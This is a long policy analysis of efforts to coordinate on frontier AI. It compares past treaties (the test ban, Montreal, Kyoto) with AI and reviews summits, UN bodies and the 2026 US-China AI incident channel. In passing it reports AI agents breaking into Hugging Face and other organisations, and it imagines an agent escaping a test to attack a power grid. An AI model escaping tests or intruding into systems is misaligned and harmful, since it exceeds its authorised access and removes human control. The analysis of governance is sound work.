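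Accounts also disagree about the scientists' role. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives scientific cooperation a central place in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) points out that nobody had proved in September 1987 that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and that negotiators agreed to leave the hole out of their calculations. She thinks advocates succeeded by presenting uncertain science as a reason for caution. Her argument matters for AI because experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe, and a treaty delayed until there was proof might come too late.

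*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and help for poorer countries. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 governments added a fund to help those countries pay for the transition, and China and India joined soon afterward. These incentives made joining cheaper than staying out, so governments didn't need to trust each other very much.

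### The Kyoto Protocol

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to finish a climate treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that required new emissions limits from rich countries without also requiring them from developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but negotiators could tell from it roughly which terms the Senate would refuse to ratify.

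The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below the 1990 level but set no limits for China or India. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States.

Polls generally found that most Americans supported the Kyoto Protocol, but few of them chose candidates based on it. Fossil fuel companies, manufacturers and some labor unions cared about it much more, and an industry coalition spent about $13 million on advertisements against it before the Kyoto meeting. Scientists had advised governments for years through a United Nations panel, so a lack of expert advice can't explain why the United States failed to ratify the treaty.

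The unanimous vote overstated the Senate's hostility to climate policy, just as the 99 to 1 vote overstated opposition to the ban on state AI laws. Some supporters of a treaty voted for the resolution because they thought China should eventually accept limits. A Senate willing to ratify a different agreement could have voted the same way.

Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap's *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) emphasizes conservative groups that cast doubt on climate science. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) mainly blames the treaty itself, which gave countries too little reason to join or comply. Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang interviewed 26 participants and observers to find out why negotiators ignored a clear warning from the Senate. The best-supported explanation was that Clinton's team had given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that would make it look committed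 to the climate. The interviews aren't conclusive, because participants may have been protecting their own reputations. If the explanation is correct, Putnam's basic model doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that leaders want a deal they can ratify.

### How AI compares

None of the four cases is a close match for AI, though each shares something with it.

| | 1963 test ban | Freeze and INF Treaty | Montreal | Kyoto | Frontier AI |
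|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fallout in milk and teeth | Fear of war | Ozone loss | Slow and spread out in 1997 | Hacking, but no catastrophe |
| Producers | A few states | Two superpowers | A few dozen companies | Nearly everyone | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Substitutes | Underground tests | Other weapons | New chemicals | Costly at the time | Weaker or more specialized AI |
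| Checking | Possible from outside | Required inspections | Production and trade records | Fuel and industry records | Chips are easier to check than their use |

The Hugging Face breach did harm, but few people felt it as personally as parents felt the news about fallout in their children's milk. The nuclear freeze campaign shows that a movement can grow around a disaster that hasn't happened, although people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and no AI system has done anything comparable. AI resembles climate change in 1997 in that its worst expected effects lie in the future, while limits would impose costs immediately.

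Frontier AI has far fewer producers than greenhouse gases do. In this respect it is more like CFCs, which governments could control by regulating only a few dozen companies. The number of AI producers could grow as training gets cheaper. The AI Risk Spectrum also describes AI as moving faster than climate change, with more immediate consequences for competition. Countries that restrict AI may fear that rivals will gain military power by continuing to develop it, which was not a concern with CFCs.

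No substitute for frontier AI is as convenient as the chemicals that replaced CFCs. A specialized model might design drugs or review contracts without being able to run a cyberattack, and some customers would be satisfied with it. But companies racing to build more general systems want the capabilities that a treaty would limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed slower development, which looks a little like DuPont's change of position in 1986. But DuPont could expect to make money from CFC substitutes, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no replacement product that a treaty would help them sell.

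Inspections were the main obstacle to a complete nuclear test ban, and governments face a similar choice with AI. They could limit only the largest training runs in declared data centers and leave out activities they can't check. That would be easier to ratify, but developers could shift their work to methods the limits didn't cover, as the nuclear powers did when they moved their tests underground.

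## International coordination on AI so far

In early December 2026, no international agreement limited how powerful an AI system anyone could train. Governments had agreed to study the risks, compare testing methods, protect human rights and warn each other about accidents.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they agreed to do | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on understanding AI risks | No penalty |
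| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish safety limits and keep models within them | Bad publicity |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Share testing methods | No penalty |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Make sure AI respects human rights and democracy | Negotiation between governments |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts; all UN members | Write yearly reports and meet | Nothing to break |
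| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | Communicate about AI incidents | No published penalty |
| US-China military understanding, 2026 | Two leaders | Keep humans involved in military decisions | No published text |

### The summits and the institutes

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The governments also backed a regular scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

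Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. In the preceding weeks, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had visited him and signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak also wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety. Few British voters considered AI a priority, so these warnings and Sunak's ambitions probably influenced his decision more than public pressure did.

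At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is the closest any summit has come to limiting development, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. When Anthropic dropped its separate promise to pause, no government could penalize it, whether or not the change was consistent with its Seoul promise.

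France called the third summit, in February 2025, the "AI Action Summit" and used it partly to attract investment. About 60 countries signed its statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. India's "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi a year later focused on spreading the benefits of AI to more countries. More than 80 countries endorsed its voluntary declaration, including the United States and China, but the American delegation said it rejected global governance of AI.

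The summits gained signatures as they moved away from safety. The interests of the host governments and Trump's return to office in January 2025 explain this better than public opinion does, since surveys found steady support for regulation over the same period.

The network of national AI institutes has done more technical work. Its members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. This work could be useful later, because two governments that agreed to limit dangerous capabilities would need tests they both trusted. But China doesn't belong to the network. In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, after the American and British institutes had removed the word from theirs.

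### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is the first international treaty on AI that can legally bind governments. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The convention binds only governments that ratify it, and it takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have done so.

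These governments must give people a way to challenge harmful uses of AI, and must consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. But they can exempt national security and most research on unreleased systems. They can also choose how to deal with private companies, a compromise that negotiators reached after the United States pressed for a treaty that mainly covered governments. A frontier developer could fully comply with the convention while developing AI as fast as it liked. If governments disagree about whether one of them has broken the convention, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, because no international court enforces it.

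In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly "global dialogue" among governments, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. An expert body appointed by the UN secretary-general had recommended both a year earlier, so expert advice clearly influenced the decision. The panel can summarize evidence but not recommend policies, and it does not cover military AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

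### The path to the September summit

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

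At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

The White House called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue, though Mint reports that the ministry said it respected the American wording. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference matters little while the two sides are only talking. It could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on "superintelligence" might not cover agents like those that broke into Hugging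 Face.

The leaders decided to start a dialogue two months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have caused that decision, but it may have influenced the incident channel. By the time American officials proposed an alert system, AI agents had broken into several organizations, and a similar intrusion across a border could easily look like an attack.

Accounts of the leaders' motives also conflict. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington sought talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks that Trump felt free to approve talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither explanation comes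 from someone who took part in the decision. Trade is a simpler explanation, since both governments wanted to extend a truce on tariffs, and a dialogue on AI gave them something else to announce without conceding much.

There is less evidence that voters or companies brought about the agreement. American polls showed broad concern about AI, but pollsters hadn't asked about an incident channel with China. Altman had supported an international body to coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than the two governments agreed to.

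### Whether the November exchange took place

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

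Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit. They discussed AI, so an exchange took place by the deadline, at least between the leaders. But public accounts of the meeting don't describe the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had expected, or name anyone who will run the channel.

The Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree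 on human control of military SI*.

Bessent gave two versions of the understanding in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would violate the first version but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

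On November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two presidents is different from rules that many countries write together.

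Domestic pressure is a more plausible cause of this announcement than of the earlier steps. Trump's party had lost both houses of Congress less than three weeks before, and a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But a president under pressure can announce guardrails to quiet his critics without intending to negotiate any.

### What a working incident channel needs

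An incident channel is meant to keep one government from mistaking an accident in another country for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers that run a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. For example, if the victim of the Hugging Face breach had been Chinese, Beijing could have asked Washington about the attack in the five days before OpenAI took responsibility, and American officials might honestly have denied knowing anything. Under California's law, incident reports go to the state, and a federal reporting requirement was still only a proposal in early December. Since November 2025, China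 has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though it did not write those rules for AI agents that escape from tests.

The two governments also need to agree on what to report. Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings but could produce so many that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's would produce fewer, but some would arrive after the damage was done. Neither threshold would require a government to report a dangerous fault that one of its companies fixed before anyone was hurt.

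Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff to answer the other, possibly at its existing AI safety institution. In the United States that could be CAISI, but the center changed leaders repeatedly in 2026, which would make it hard for a Chinese official to build a relationship with anyone there. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks the most serious cases, such as an intrusion into systems that control nuclear weapons, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

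Even a prompt answer may not be believed. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack, and the Americans then report that it was an accident. The value of that report depends on how often the Americans would say the same thing after a real attack.

| How often attackers would successfully claim an accident | Chance of an attack after the message |
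|---|---|
| Always | 30% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| One time in ten | 4% |

In the second row, for example, the chance is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 18%, assuming that the Americans always report real accidents. The figures are invented, but they show that a channel on which anyone can lie freely is worthless. The Americans could make lying harder by sharing the agent's logs, but the logs might also reveal how their model works or where its defenses are weak. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

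Both governments also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September announcement doesn't commit either side to answer within a set time. A weekly test message, with a named official responsible for replying, would be an inexpensive way to check whether the channel works.

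### Scientists, petitions and the Security Council

American and Chinese experts outside government have discussed the risks of AI for longer than their governments have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began holding meetings on AI and national security in 2019, and the participants worked on a shared glossary. Leading scientists from both countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

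Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons came eight months after that meeting and five years after the Brookings talks began. The experts may have helped by showing officials which subjects they could discuss safely, much as Soviet and American scientists did during the Cold War. But the timing alone doesn't show that the experts persuaded either leader, since both governments already had good military reasons to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

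The signers of two public appeals in 2025 asked for much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments had not done so. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement resembles the bill that Bernie Sanders later sponsored. The two appeals show that some people in both the United States and China would support limits, but there is little evidence that either appeal affected the talks between Washington and Beijing.

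On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The council is one of the few international bodies that can issue orders binding on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The briefing created no obligations. It also came too late to have prompted the US-China incident channel, because American officials had proposed an alert system before the summit began. But Altman and Amodei made the case for international action directly to governments that have no frontier AI developers of their own.

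### What each government says and does

Trump has refused to slow American AI development, and his officials describe U.S. companies' lead as a form of defense. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best protection against foreign AI was for American developers to "maintain their substantial lead," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance." The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

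American policy mostly matches these statements. The government relies on voluntary promises from American companies and uses export controls to slow Chinese ones. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Chinese government threatened to retaliate.

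China's leaders sound more willing to accept limits. They support a role for the United Nations, have proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, and say that AI must stay under human control. China also requires companies to get official approval before offering many AI services to the public, though the purpose is at least as much to control political content as to make AI safe.

China's actions are harder to distinguish from racing. Chinese companies keep releasing stronger models, and the government supports new data centers and domestic chips. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. China also has an interest in calling for cooperation while it is behind, because a dialogue might discourage Washington from tightening export controls further. Chinese statements are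 therefore weak evidence of what limits Beijing would accept, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to cap its largest training runs or let the other inspect its data centers. Such an offer from China would be much better evidence of its intentions than another speech about human control. The United States could test those intentions by proposing the same limits on both countries' companies, but that would require Trump to consider a slowdown.

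### First steps or a substitute for limits

None of the agreements so far clearly reduces racing. The Seoul promises come closest in principle, but a company that falls behind can rewrite its own limits. The military understanding might restrain how armies use AI once it is in writing, but it would not slow the development of more powerful models. The other measures improve communication or protect people from particular uses of AI.

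Better communication is still worth having. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit." Neither the dialogue nor the channel needs the Senate's consent, and officials who handle small incidents together may learn which of the other side's claims they can trust. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty.

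The Cold War hotline is weak evidence that one step leads to the next, because fear after the Cuban missile crisis could explain both the hotline and the treaty equally well. The two sides also kept building nuclear weapons for decades while the hotline was in use.

A modest agreement could take the place of a stronger one. Most people will never read the details of an incident channel, but they may hear that Trump and Xi have agreed on "guardrails" and conclude that governments are dealing with the problem. Public demand for limits could then fall even though AI development had not slowed. Companies and governments could also cite the talks as a reason to reject binding rules.

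A channel could also encourage both sides to take more risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious AI accident involving both countries, and 20% of such accidents would lead to a conflict. The yearly risk of conflict is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. A channel that halves the chance of escalation would reduce this to 1%. But if the channel made leaders feel safe enough to race harder, and accidents became twice as common, the risk of conflict would return to 2%. Nobody knows whether leaders would react this way, and in 2026 both governments were already racing without waiting for a hotline.

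The arguments for the channel therefore outweigh the objection to it, provided that nobody mistakes it for a limit on AI. At the present pace of development, an accident could start a conflict if there were no channel. The objection applies more to vague promises of guardrails, which bring the same political credit but don't provide a working phone line. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a written definition of an incident would be a modest but useful result.
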